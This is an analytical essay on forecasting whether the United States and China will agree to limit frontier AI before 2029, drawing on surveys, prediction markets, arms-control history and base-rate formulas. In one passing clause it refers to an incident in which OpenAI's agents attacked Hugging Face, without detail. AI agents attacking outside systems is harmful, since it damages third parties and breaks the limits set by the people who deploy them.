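The survey's results on Taiwan matter for any US–China agreement on AI. 70% of respondents believed that China would try to take the island by force within ten years, up from 50% two years earlier. More than 40% expected another world war in that time, and the most common answer to where it would start was Taiwan or the nearby seas. In the CFR survey, 53% said that a conflict between the United States and China would fragment AI governance, and Brandt and Segal conclude that it would put a bilateral agreement out of reach. Someone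 who expects such a conflict within ten years and agrees with that conclusion should give a low probability to a treaty by 2036.

How low depends on the chance of a war. The Atlantic Council's 70% is the share of people who agreed with a statement, not the probability of a war. If everyone who agreed thought an attack more likely than not, and everyone else thought it less likely than not, the average probability could be anything from 35% to 85%. Wehsener and colleagues reported a 27% probability of a different event, deadly Chinese military action in contested territory by 2028.

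One of the survey's main results was that most respondents expected China to be the leading economic power by 2036. Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, two of the Atlantic Council's own specialists in international economics, replied that the respondents were very likely wrong, because the American economy was $10 trillion larger in 2024 and China would not close the gap until 2041 at 2025 growth rates. A respondent who knows a lot about NATO may know little about Chinese growth or AI.

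### Predictions in words

Most analysts who write about a US–China deal don't give a numerical probability. Readers can still score predictions that name an event and a deadline and give some idea of how likely the event is.

The Center for American Progress came close to making a scorable forecast in September 2026, when it wrote that "no one should expect the September dialogue to produce an AI treaty". The event and date are clear, but it gives no probability. There was no treaty, so if "no one should expect" means a probability of 1%, the Brier score is 0.0001, and if it means 20%, the score is 0.04. Both are good scores, but hardly anybody expected a treaty that month, so the prediction is little evidence that its writers forecast better than other observers.

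The same report proposed five results for the talks:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a shared definition of a genuine security threat from frontier AI
- a working group on slowing development, with a date for its next meeting
- a declaration that both countries should publish research on controlling AI
- a joint statement by the two presidents

The incident channel announced on 25 September was close to the first of the Center's five steps, and the promise of another exchange by November was part of the third. But the two governments gave separate accounts instead of a joint statement. The Center was arguing for these steps, not predicting them, so it would be unfair to score them as five forecasts with one or two successes.

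On 2 June 2026 the historian Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that he saw "little sign of an AI arms control agreement" between the United States and China. This prediction is vaguer because it describes the situation in June and has no deadline, so an agreement in 2028 would not prove it wrong. He spends most of the paper arguing that the two countries should reach such an agreement. He reasons that China needs to negotiate now because being behind exposes it to an American first move. Salib argues the opposite, that Beijing will refuse any deal that keeps it in second place. Ferguson's own history supports Salib, since he writes that the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss arms limits until it had caught up.

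His claim about Taiwan comes closest to being testable. He thinks a crisis over the island's chip industry is much nearer than most experts assume, and he criticises those who expect Xi to wait until the Taiwanese election of January 2028. A crisis before then would support his view, but he gives no probability, so the absence of one would not clearly count against it.

Some predictions also depend on a condition that nobody has tested. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause". A conditional question could ask whether China would pause if the United States did, but Metaculus would have to annul it because the United States has not paused. *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years*, from Brookings, another Washington think tank, does set a time limit. But a forecast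 of how AI will "influence" relations can be scored only if it also names an event that either happens or doesn't.

Words such as "unlikely" and "dim prospect" are ambiguous even when the event and date are clear. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, the answers ran from 20% to 80%. The five options in CFR's treaty question are ambiguous in the same way, so two respondents who both chose "unlikely" may have had 5% and 35% in mind.

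### Can the experts be compared with the crowds?

The table lists the surveys alongside the Metaculus forecast of an agreement to limit frontier AI. The last column shows what kind of number each result is.

| Source | Who answered, and when | Subject | Result | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt and Segal | 362 responses, April–June 2026 | Coherence of AI governance in 2035 | 29 out of 100 | Degree |
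| Brandt and Segal | Same | A binding treaty would concentrate AI capabilities | 43% | Share of respondents |
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts and superforecasters, May–June 2026 | US, UK or EU restricts a first release by 2030 | 50% | Probability |
| Atlantic Council | 447 people, November–December 2025 | China tries to take Taiwan by force within ten years | 70% | Share of respondents |
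| Metaculus | 144 forecasters, 4 June 2026 | US–China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 | 9% | Probability |

Only the LEAP and Metaculus figures are on the same scale, and they describe different events. Their order makes sense, since one government acting alone should be more likely than two acting together. But the order doesn't show whether the LEAP experts would have given the US–China agreement 9%, 3% or 20%.

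The CFR score is consistent with almost any forecast of a treaty. In October 2025 the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance that both the United States and China would be party to an AI treaty by 2035. Someone who accepts that forecast could still score coherence at 29, because a treaty between two countries would leave Europe, India and others with their own rules. Someone who put the chance of a treaty at 2% could also choose 29 if they expected common technical standards without one.

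The evidence is mixed on whether experts would do better than crowds on the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts performed about equally on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. *Long range subjective probability*, a study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Specialist knowledge might help in forecasting an AI treaty because, as with nuclear proliferation, a few governments decide in secret on a technical subject. But a treaty, like a border change, can also follow from a sudden political break that specialists don't foresee.

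CFR's treaty question would be a good way to compare expert and crowd forecasts. It already has a deadline, a verification requirement and a model in the nuclear safeguards system. If CFR asked for a percentage instead of offering five verbal answers, and a platform such as Metaculus posted the question with the same wording, experts and the crowd would be forecasting the same treaty for the first time.

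## What past agreements suggest about the odds

The crowd's 9% forecast for a US–China limit on frontier AI before 2029 is hard to judge on its own because such a limit has no direct precedent. In such cases, forecasters usually look at how often similar agreements were reached in the past and how long they took to negotiate. Oliver Guest's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, is one of the most detailed attempts to do this for AI.

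### Guest's estimate of four years

Guest considered an agreement he called CHARTS, which would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI systems with goals that conflict with human ones. Governments would judge the risk of a run by its size and methods, check compliance through inspections and features built into chips, and keep AI chips away from countries outside the agreement. These terms are far stricter than the 2029 question requires.

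He thought CHARTS would need a "risk awareness moment", after which concern about extreme risks from AI is high enough to make extreme measures possible, though not inevitable. He gave a 90% chance that policymakers in at least one of the two countries would need to have such a moment, and about 60% that the public in one of them would have to be alarmed too. One worried government might be enough, because it could offer the other something in return.

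Guest then assumed that these moments had happened in both countries, among policymakers and the public, and that at least ten people in AI governance were working mainly on the agreement. Given this, he estimated a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would settle what they wanted, and a 70% chance that serious negotiations with China would follow. The product is 42%, which he rounded to 40%. By "serious" he meant negotiations that would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe, or the loss of any chance to prevent one, came first. Both estimates are personal judgements, as Guest searched for data on how many proposed international agreements governments conclude and found none he could use.

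For the length of the negotiations he did have data. He averaged five reference classes, weighting each by how relevant he considered it.

| Reference class | Weight | Average years | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties on strategic nuclear arms | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements on a category of nuclear weapons (SALT I, the 1987 missile treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty) | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
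| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Weighted average | 100% | | 4.5 |

The inspection agreements account for two fifths of the average, though they have only a fifth of the weight. Without them, the average would be 3.3 years. Guest timed them from the day a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the day its inspection agreement took effect, but timed the other classes only to signature. The two nuclear classes also overlap, since both include SALT I, the first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms.

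Guest then adjusted the 4.5 years for how AI differs from the historical cases. He expected frightened leaders to move faster, although they might also go slowly while they learned which safety measures work. Language models might help negotiators find compromises, but AI is somewhat harder to verify than nuclear weapons, and international agreements have become rarer since the Cold War. His final estimate was four years from the risk awareness moments to a signature, with a 90% chance that it would take between two and eight. He gave a 70% chance that the agreement would be in force, or that countries would mostly be following it, within six months of signature.

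He did not give an overall probability, because he had not estimated how likely a risk awareness moment was or how much time would remain after it. But his figures allow a rough calculation. He imagined the negotiating time as roughly lognormal, a lopsided curve with a long tail of slow cases. With a median of four years and a range of two to eight, that curve gives about a 6% chance of a signature within 25 months. So even if both countries had reached their risk awareness moments on 4 December 2026, the chance of CHARTS before 2029 would be 40% of 6%, or between 2% and 3%. If they had reached them in mid-July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it would be about 5%.

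### The follow-up

A follow-up written the same year at the Bristol AI Safety Centre tried to estimate what Guest had left out. It covered only policymakers, because researchers disagree about how much public opinion influences American policy, and surveys in China had hardly asked about extreme AI risks. It gave a 44% chance that American policymakers were already at a risk awareness moment in 2023, citing warnings to Congress from prominent scientists and heads of AI companies. For China, it gave 57% in one place and 54% in another. It gave a 60% chance that the moment would come by 2026 if it had not already.

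The author guessed that negotiations would then take one or two years, but deferred to Guest's estimate of four because Guest had studied the question longer. Inspections would need another six to twelve months to start. The follow-up mainly argued that a treaty on computing power would stop being useful once the economy depended on AI too heavily for governments to restrain it. This might happen about two years before transformative AI, meaning AI that could raise world economic growth above 20% a year. A review of forecasts put the median date for transformative AI at 2045, with a 10% chance by 2025.

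Together, these figures imply a risk awareness moment in 2026, a signature in 2030, inspections by 2031 and a last useful date of about 2043. The follow-up concluded that there was at least a 40% chance of enough time, an overall judgement that was not calculated from the earlier figures. This estimate is unrelated to Guest's 40% chance of serious negotiations, and neither figure is the probability of a treaty.

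The gap between 2031 and 2043 has probably shrunk. In June 2026 Metaculus users expected the first general AI system in August 2033. General AI is a different milestone from transformative AI, but if the two arrived together, the last useful date would be 2031, when inspections would only be starting. Nobody can score the forecast of a 60% chance of a risk awareness moment by 2026, because the definition of such a moment includes no test. Trump's rejection of international cooperation at the United Nations in September suggests that the American government, at least, has not reached one.

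### Security agreements between the United States and China

None of Guest's classes consists of US–China agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021) describes the main military ones. The two defence ministries agreed on regular talks about safety at sea in 1998 and set up a telephone link in 2008. In 2014 they signed the *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2014), about telling each other of major military activities, and the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2014), about encounters between ships and aircraft. They added an annex to each in 2015. That makes six documents in four separate years.

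Four of the six agreements created or improved a way of exchanging information, and the other two set rules for encounters. None limits the number or power of any weapon. The *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1998) is typical in that it commits the two sides to consult. It took effect the day they signed it (U.S. Department of State, *Maritime Matters*, 1998), so it did not have to wait for ratification.

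This record is encouraging for an AI incident channel, since the two governments have put channels in writing more often than anything else. It also suggests how long written terms might take. The memorandum on encounters opens by referring to a discussion between Obama and Xi in June 2013, 17 months before the signing. Officials held several rounds of negotiations in both capitals to have results ready for the November 2014 summit, according to The National Interest's *MOUs*. At the same pace, written terms for the incident channel announced in September 2026 would be ready in February 2028.

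Four of the six documents date from 2014 and 2015. The Pentagon reported 41 contacts with the Chinese military in 2014, the most in any year up to 2020. Under the first Trump administration there were never more than 20 a year. Agreements plausibly came when officials met often. On AI, the two governments held one dedicated official meeting, in May 2024, and then none for two years.

The record is much worse for agreements that set limits. In November 2014 the White House said it would give priority to a mechanism for the United States and China to warn each other of ballistic missile launches, according to an article republished by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. Ten years later China gave notice of one missile test, and the United States did the same once. Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) reports that an American official said an actual agreement would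 be better. The two countries still had no agreement even on advance notice, which does not limit either side's weapons.

Beijing has long declined to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons, arguing that Washington and Moscow have far larger arsenals and should go first. It held one round of arms-control talks with the United States in November 2023, showed no interest in the American proposals and refused a second meeting. If China believes it is behind in AI, it can make the same argument about limits on training.

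The US–China record is better if multilateral treaties count. Both countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996. These treaties help in forecasting whether the two governments can accept a common limit, but not whether they can negotiate one between themselves.

### Arms control from first talks to signature

Rivals also negotiated limits during the Cold War, and the table gives the dates for four US–Soviet agreements. The hotline dates come from EBSCO, a publisher of reference works. The dates for the hotline's upgrade come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Hotline* and the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984). The dates for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) come from the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic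 Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) (SALT II)*, the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* and an encyclopedia entry, *SALT Treaties*.

| Agreement | Proposal or decision to negotiate | Talks began | Signed | Talks to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | December 1962 | April 1963 | 20 June 1963 | 2 months |
| Hotline upgrade | May 1983 | August 1983 | 17 July 1984 | 11 months |
| SALT I | July 1968 | November 1969 | 26 May 1972 | 2 years 6 months |
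| SALT II | – | November 1972 | June 1979 | 6 years 7 months |

Both communication agreements took less than a year to negotiate, while the limits on weapons took between two and a half and nearly seven years. Beijing confirmed the AI dialogue on 19 May 2026. If the two governments had begun negotiating a limit that day and moved as fast as in SALT I, they would sign in November 2028, about six weeks before the 2029 deadline. At the pace of SALT II, they would sign in December 2032.

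These dates are optimistic for two reasons. Nothing the governments have announced suggests that their dialogue is about limiting AI development, and 16 months passed between the decision to hold SALT and the first session. SALT I took almost four years from that decision. At the same pace, a US–China limit would come in April 2030.

The table also leaves out talks that failed. The first Trump administration wanted a treaty covering all Russian nuclear weapons and invited China to take part, but China declined and Russia did not agree to the broader treaty. Biden and Vladimir Putin started a dialogue on strategic stability in 2021, which ended with the invasion of Ukraine. The US–China talks of November 2023 also produced no new limit. Negotiating times show how long successful talks took, but a forecaster also needs to know how often talks succeed, and Guest could not find that figure.

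According to the Congressional Research Service, Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned nuclear forces much. This should raise the forecast a little, because a US–China deal could likewise cap training runs at a level neither country expected to reach for several years. Such a cap could still count as a limit on frontier AI, and it would be much easier to sign than CHARTS.

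Joint statements need less preparation than either type of agreement. In January 2022 the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races, although relations among them were poor. The five countries could probably agree on a similar statement on AI before 2029, and they already meet regularly on nuclear matters.

### What leaders have agreed when they met

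American and Chinese presidents have met six times since AI became a regular subject between them: in Woodside in 2023, Lima in 2024, Busan in 2025, and Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. Every meeting except Busan produced some result on AI. The results were a promise of talks, the sentence on nuclear weapons, a promise of a dialogue, an incident channel and the "minimum guardrails". Forecasters therefore have good reason to expect some announcement on AI at the next summit.

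However, no meeting produced a joint text on AI or a clear limit. Leaders can approve a channel or a principle in an afternoon, but their staffs must agree on every word of a joint text in two languages beforehand.

The 2014 summit shows that such preparation is possible. It produced the two military memoranda and a joint climate announcement in which each president set an emissions target for his own country. The climate announcement may be the best precedent for a limit on AI that a summit could deliver. Each government would announce its own threshold in a shared document, and neither would have a legal duty to the other. Whether that counted as an agreement to limit frontier AI would depend on the resolution criteria.

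### A rule for events that have never happened

Forecasters often start from Laplace's rule of succession when they estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Under this rule, an event that has happened s times in n trials has a (s + 1)/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next trial. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* describes a version in which something that has not happened for N years has a 1/(N + 2) chance of happening in the next year.

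Laplace's rule works for coin tosses, which are separate trials, but time doesn't divide naturally into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate the problem in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* with two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. From the same record, the one who treats the decade as a single trial calculates a 67% chance that the next decade will also have no earthquakes, while the one who treats each year as a trial calculates 52%.

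The solution is to make the trials as short as possible. Suppose an event has not happened in t years, and the forecaster wants the chance that it will happen in the next m years. Divide each year into k slices, so that there are tk quiet slices so far. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next slice is quiet is (tk + 1)/(tk + 2), the chance for the one after it is (tk + 2)/(tk + 3), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving

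(tk + 1)/(tk + mk + 1).

As k grows, this approaches t/(t + m). The chance that the event does happen within m years is therefore

m/(t + m).

For a US–China limit, m is 2.08 years, counted from 4 December 2026 to the start of 2029. The value of t depends on the date from which the forecaster starts counting.

| Clock starts | Event | t, in years | Chance of a limit before 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
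| 1 January 1979 | The two countries establish diplomatic relations | 47.9 | 4% |
| 24 September 1996 | Both sign the nuclear test ban | 30.2 | 6% |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 4.0 | 34% |
| 14 May 2024 | First official AI talks | 2.6 | 45% |
| 19 May 2026 | Beijing confirms a new AI dialogue | 0.5 | 79% |

The formula has only two inputs, the time that has passed without a limit and the time left until the deadline. The deadline fixes the second, so the answer depends on the start date used for the first. The chance of a limit reaches 50% after as much time again as has passed since the start date. If the count starts in 1979, a limit becomes more likely than not in late 2074. If it starts in May 2024, that happens in June 2029.

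Choosing a start date also means choosing a reference class. A count from 1979 includes every year in which the two governments had diplomatic relations and did not agree between themselves to limit any strategic technology. But for most of that time nobody was asking them to limit AI, so those years are weak evidence of refusal. A count from May 2024 includes only the time since officials first met to discuss AI. That period is relevant, but so short that the result is little evidence about the two governments.

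The 79% in the last row is misleading. It is based on only six and a half months in which the governments have agreed to talk about AI but have not limited it. Sevilla and Erdil's formula in effect adds one imaginary success to the record, which makes very rare events look too likely when the record is short. They warn about this problem and consider the formula a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait. The history of arms control gives such a reason, so the 45% deserves little weight.

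Giving 93% of the weight to the estimate that starts counting in 1979 and 7% to the one that starts in May 2024 produces a forecast of about 7%. The crowd's 9% forecast from June would also fall to about 7% by early December if its annual rate stayed the same. The crowd's forecast is therefore close to what history suggests, with a small allowance for the chance that AI is different.

The method of calculation also matters when the record is short. A forecaster's profile on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site gives a spreadsheet formula that applies Laplace's rule to days, then assumes the same daily chance until the deadline. Counting from 1979, the formula gives 4%, the same as m/(t + m). Counting from May 2024, it gives 56%, compared with 45% from m/(t + m), because it doesn't lower the daily chance as more days pass without an agreed limit.

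The start date matters much less when the event has happened before. For an event that occurred S times in T years, the chance of another within m years is 1 − (1 + m/T)^−(S+1), with S replacing S + 1 if the record begins with the first occurrence. The US and Chinese militaries signed agreements in four years, so the chance of another before 2029 is 19% counted from 1979 and 24% counted from the first agreement in 1998. These figures cover any military agreement. A written agreement on the AI channel should be more likely, since both governments have already announced a dialogue, but no choice of start date would raise 19% to 45%.

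Counting meetings avoids the problem of time, because each summit is a natural trial. After six meetings without a limit, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 8 chance at the next one and a 36% chance over the next four. Six meetings are too few to show that a limit is rare, so these estimates are as unreliable as the 45%, which has the same problem. If a forecaster included all meetings between the two countries' leaders since 1979, the chance would fall sharply.

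### The case against base rates

The usual objection to this reasoning is that AI is unlike anything past agreements covered. During the Cold War, governments negotiated over weapons they owned, whereas private companies build AI for sale and release new models every few months. Many generations of models would come out during a negotiation as long as SALT II. Governments worried about AI would have to move faster or give up, so the average pace of old treaties may not apply.

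The other part of the objection is that incidents can speed up agreements. The hotline and the partial ban on nuclear tests both came within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the test ban put a real limit on testing. A forecast made in September 1962 from the average pace of arms control would have missed the test ban.

But negotiators could agree on the test ban quickly because they had been discussing tests since 1958 and the treaty still allowed both sides to test underground. The Soviet Union accepted the hotline only once it was separate from general disarmament, and limits on missiles came almost ten years after the crisis. The United States and China have no half-finished draft agreement on AI to return to, so an accident in 2027 would probably raise the odds of a communication channel or joint statement more than the odds of a limit on AI.

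AI's novelty can also lower the odds. Guest allowed for all the differences he could think of, including fear, better negotiating tools and harder verification, and his estimate fell only from 4.5 years to 4. Rejecting the historical record does not justify a high forecast either, because the remaining evidence is two and a half years of AI diplomacy, which could support almost any number.

A forecaster can accept the objection and still use the record by estimating how much more likely a limit is in any given year now than it has been on average since 1979. If it is k times as likely, the formula becomes km/(t + km), which gives 8% for twice as likely, 12% for three times and 18% for five times. The crowd's forecast is therefore roughly right if a limit is about twice as likely as its historical average. That seems reasonable, given that the leaders have met three times in a year and put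 AI on the agenda each time. Anyone who forecasts 20% or more should be able to explain why a limit is now over five times as likely.

### Arguing from current policy

Other forecasters reason from what governments are doing now rather than from past agreements. One example is a comment, marked as a bot's, on Manifold's *Will China and the US become AI partners in 2026?* The market covers the lifting of chip controls and a jointly developed frontier model, and the bot bet on No at 19%. It wrote that chip controls had tightened with each round, that no political constituency wanted them removed, and that no major American company would risk the backlash from a joint venture. It estimated the probability at about 8%, mostly to allow for an unexpected diplomatic breakthrough.

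On 9 May the market gave a 16% chance that the United States would lift its controls on top-tier chips for China by the end of the year. The controls dated from October 2022, so the m/(t + m) rule gave 15%. The bot's 8% was probably the better forecast, because lifting the controls requires someone in Washington to want it, and with less than eight months left, anyone following the news could see whether someone did. The administration's approval of limited H200 chip sales in January weakened this argument, but those sales fell well short of lifting the controls.

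The same method gives a low forecast for a limit on AI before 2029. Trump wants to leave AI development largely unrestricted, his government fears losing its lead, and Beijing doesn't want to be locked into second place. Because Trump's term ends after the deadline, his policy is a better guide to this question than to those with deadlines in 2035 or 2040.

Declared policy can change without warning, though. China long opposed an agreement on military encounters before signing one in November 2014. It also resisted a statement on AI and nuclear weapons for months before Xi affirmed one in Lima. A forecaster who relied on China's stated position would have been wrong both times. Both changes came at summits and required few concessions from Beijing, so they are better evidence that it might reverse itself and accept a joint statement on AI than that it might accept a limit.

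The bot allowed for such reversals by giving a diplomatic breakthrough a few percentage points, but it didn't explain that number in its comment. Estimating how often governments abandon a firm position also requires a reference class, in which a forecaster can count the cases where they did.

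## How accurate the resolved forecasts have been

The historical record and the crowd's June forecast both imply a chance of about 7% that the United States and China will limit frontier AI before 2029. Both estimates could still be wrong, and one test is how accurate forecasts have been on questions that have already resolved. Only about a dozen such questions exist, and most concern American policy or small diplomatic steps.

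The oldest question opened in January 2022, after a US commission on AI and national security recommended a regular high-level dialogue with China. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next six months, will U.S. and China announce the establishment* (2022) would resolve Yes if the two governments announced an ongoing dialogue that had emerging technologies, such as AI, as a core component. The 80 forecasters' final probability of Yes was 1%. The answer was almost certainly No, because the governments did not announce AI talks until November 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023).

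Polymarket had a contract on whether the United States would pass an AI safety law in 2025. A law capping the number of parameters in a model would have been enough for a Yes. Struct's *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* lists 499 traders and $110,000 in trades. The contract resolved No, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*. The price of Yes fell 0.4 cents on the last recorded day, so it was probably about 0.4 cents the day before.

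### The scorecard

The table gives the last dated forecast before each outcome was known and its Brier score on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Question | Platform | Deadline | Last forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue on emerging technologies | RAND | June 2022 | 1% | No (almost certainly) | 0.0001 |
| US nuclear review affirms human control | Metaculus | By 2024 | 78% | Yes | 0.0484 |
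| US restricts Chinese developers' cloud access | Metaculus | Before 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| US and China party to an AI treaty | Metaculus | 1 January 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| US–China AI treaty, given a TikTok ban or sale | Metaculus | 2025 (probably) | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Manifold | 23 March 2025 | 29% | No (by its rules) | 0.0841 |
| US limits on compute capacity | Metaculus | Before 2026 | 0.1% | No | 0.000001 |
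| US AI safety law | Polymarket | End of 2025 | 0.4% | No | 0.00002 |
| Broad new US export controls on AI | RAND | End of 2025 | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| US relief for China from AI export restrictions | Polymarket | 22 May 2026 | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| US–China AI safety channel | Polymarket | 22 May 2026 | 8% | Yes (probably) | 0.8464 |

The table leaves out the 2025 question on signing a treaty, which is nearly the same as the question on being party to one. It also leaves out RAND's question 1679, because its answer depends on whether the export directive to Anthropic counted.

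The average score is 0.09, and 85% of the total comes from the contract on the AI safety channel. The average is uncertain because that contract's outcome depends on how one Polymarket rule was read, and the evidence for a Yes is the price of 100 cents that Orrery recorded after the deadline. If the contract resolved No, its 8% price would score 0.0064 and the table's average would fall to 0.014, which would make the crowd's record on AI diplomacy look excellent instead of mediocre. The 47% price from the first days of trading would score 0.28 with a Yes and 0.22 with a No.

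Scoring only the last forecasts also makes the crowd look more accurate than it was for most of the time before each deadline. RAND's forecasters gave broad export controls about 55% in early May 2025, which would score 0.30, and did not fall to 5% until the year was almost over. Anyone can lower a forecast as a deadline approaches and nothing happens. An Astral Codex Ten reader complained that many forecasts in the blog's 2025 contest were basically "linear interpolation from base rate to zero". It would be fairer to score forecasts made at a fixed time, such as six months before each deadline, but the surviving readings are too patchy for that.

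### Why always saying No does so well

Nine of the 11 outcomes were No, so answering 0% every time would have given a perfect score on those nine. The crowds' scores on the same nine add up to 0.097, mostly because of the Manifold market on autonomous weapons.

Across the whole table, the crowds were more accurate than always forecasting No, with an average score of 0.09 against 0.18 (lower is better). But nearly all of their advantage comes from the question on the nuclear review, in which the United States stated its own policy and didn't need anyone else's agreement. Without that question, the averages are 0.094 for the crowds and 0.100 for always forecasting No.

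Always forecasting No is a bad strategy on most political questions. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found that 40.2% of political contracts on Kalshi and 30.7% on Polymarket, the two largest exchanges, resolved Yes. The strategy works for AI agreements because question writers mostly choose events that would be the first of their kind. Under the logarithmic score, however, a 0% forecast for an event that happens receives an infinite penalty.

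Metaculus's baseline score of 98.2 for the 2025 treaty question has the same weakness. It looks nearly perfect, but a wide range of opinions would have earned something similar. The question was open for 0.81 years, so the average time left was about 0.40 years. If a forecaster believed in a constant chance r of a treaty each year and lowered the forecast daily as time ran out, the score would be

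100 × (1 + 0.40 × log₂(1 − r)).

A forecaster who thought a treaty had a 3% chance each year would score 98.2, the same as the community. One who put the chance at 10% each year would score 94, and one who thought a treaty impossible would score 100, so forecasters with very different views of US–China relations would score within six points of each other. If a treaty had come into force, a forecast of 1.2% would have scored about −540 for each day that forecast stood.

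### A trade question that could go either way

The two governments reach agreements on trade much more often than on AI. Good Judgment Open's *When will the US and China next sign or announce any agreement* (2025) opened on 30 May 2025 and covered agreements on tariffs or export controls. For an agreement to count, both governments had to acknowledge it publicly, and a joint statement was enough.

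| Period | Final crowd forecast |
|---|---|
| Before 25 July 2025 | 51% |
| 25 July to 18 September 2025 | 35% |
| 19 September to 13 November 2025 | 11% |
| Not before 14 November 2025 | 3% |

An agreement on 11 June resolved the question in favour of the earliest period, 12 days after the question opened. If that period is treated as a single Yes-or-No question, the 51% forecast has a squared error of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for a coin toss and 2,400 times the error of a 1% forecast for a treaty that doesn't happen. But the trade forecast was far more informative than the treaty forecast. It put the chance of an agreement by mid-November at 97% and made the correct period the most likely one. Its squared errors for all four answers add up to 0.38, about half the 0.75 from giving each answer 25%.

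This was also a single question with 25 forecasters, while older questions on the site averaged 156, so it is weak evidence of how well such crowds do in general. Polymarket's contract on a US–China trade deal in 2025 also resolved Yes, according to Orrery's *US-China trade deal in 2025?*, so always forecasting No would have been wrong both times. Trade officials had a truce to extend and tariffs to bargain over, and they had issued a joint statement as recently as 12 May. Forecasters of an AI agreement had no comparable series of recent deals to extrapolate from.

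### Do markets overprice unlikely events?

Most forecasts of AI agreements are below 10%, and betting prices in that range are known to be biased upward. Bettors tend to pay too much for long shots and too little for favourites, so events that trade at 8 cents usually happen less than 8% of the time.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million Polymarket trades made between November 2022 and March 2026 to compare the price of every purchase in a resolved market with what the share finally paid. In politics, purchases below 10 cents lost 16% on average with each contract weighted equally and 46% with each dollar weighted equally. At a price of 8 cents, losses of that size would mean that the event happens about 7% or 4% of the time, respectively.

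Across all subjects, the return on contracts bought below 10 cents depends on the method. These purchases lost 6% when each contract had equal weight and 19% when each dollar did, although the margin of error for the 19% loss includes zero. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe combined related contracts into groups and gave each group equal weight, the purchases gained 4%. Groups with many contracts tended to have worse returns on long shots.

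Long shots in prediction markets tend to pay out less often than their prices imply. In the Trump–Xi market in May, however, two of the six cheapest contracts seem to have paid out. One summit can't overturn a pattern found across hundreds of thousands of markets, but it shows that lowering the odds of all long shots can make a particular forecast worse.

Le's study used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025 to measure calibration, or how closely forecast probabilities match how often events happen. Le converted each price p into log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and estimated the factor by which to multiply them to match the outcomes. A factor above 1 means prices are too close to 50%. The factor was 1.73 for political contracts on Kalshi with more than a month left, and averaged 1.45 for political contracts on Polymarket. Ignoring a smaller correction in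 Le's formula, a price of 10 cents on these contracts would mean a probability of about 2% on Kalshi and 4% on Polymarket.

These corrections are rough guides for AI agreements. Many of Le's political contracts are on elections, whose results officials certify on a known date. The study also excludes prices below 5 cents, so it can't show whether events that trade at 1% happen 1% or 0.1% of the time. Neither study covers Metaculus, the source of most of the treaty forecasts. Its users submit probabilities instead of trading contracts.

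### The cost of waiting for a distant deadline

Part of the bias comes from the interest traders give up, whatever they believe about the outcome. A trader who buys No on a treaty before 2030 must leave the money on the exchange until the question resolves or someone else buys the position. That money could earn interest elsewhere, so even a trader who is nearly certain of No will pay less for it than that confidence would justify.

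Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, use the example of a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, "No" shares traded at around 96 cents. A trader who bought $1,000 worth would have earned about 4.2% by the end of the year, roughly what a savings account might have paid. The 4-cent discount mostly compensated traders for waiting until the contract paid out, rather than reflecting a 4% chance that he would return.

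To measure how the cost of waiting for settlement affects prices, Gebele and Matthes selected Polymarket contracts that ran for at least two weeks and in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for seven straight days without a later reversal. They used the highest prices at each length of time before settlement to estimate what a certain dollar was worth. Near-certain contracts look more underpriced the further they are from settlement, and adjusting for the cost of waiting removed between 48% and 88% of this pattern. The adjustment may be too large, because some of the discount could reflect real doubt about the outcome.

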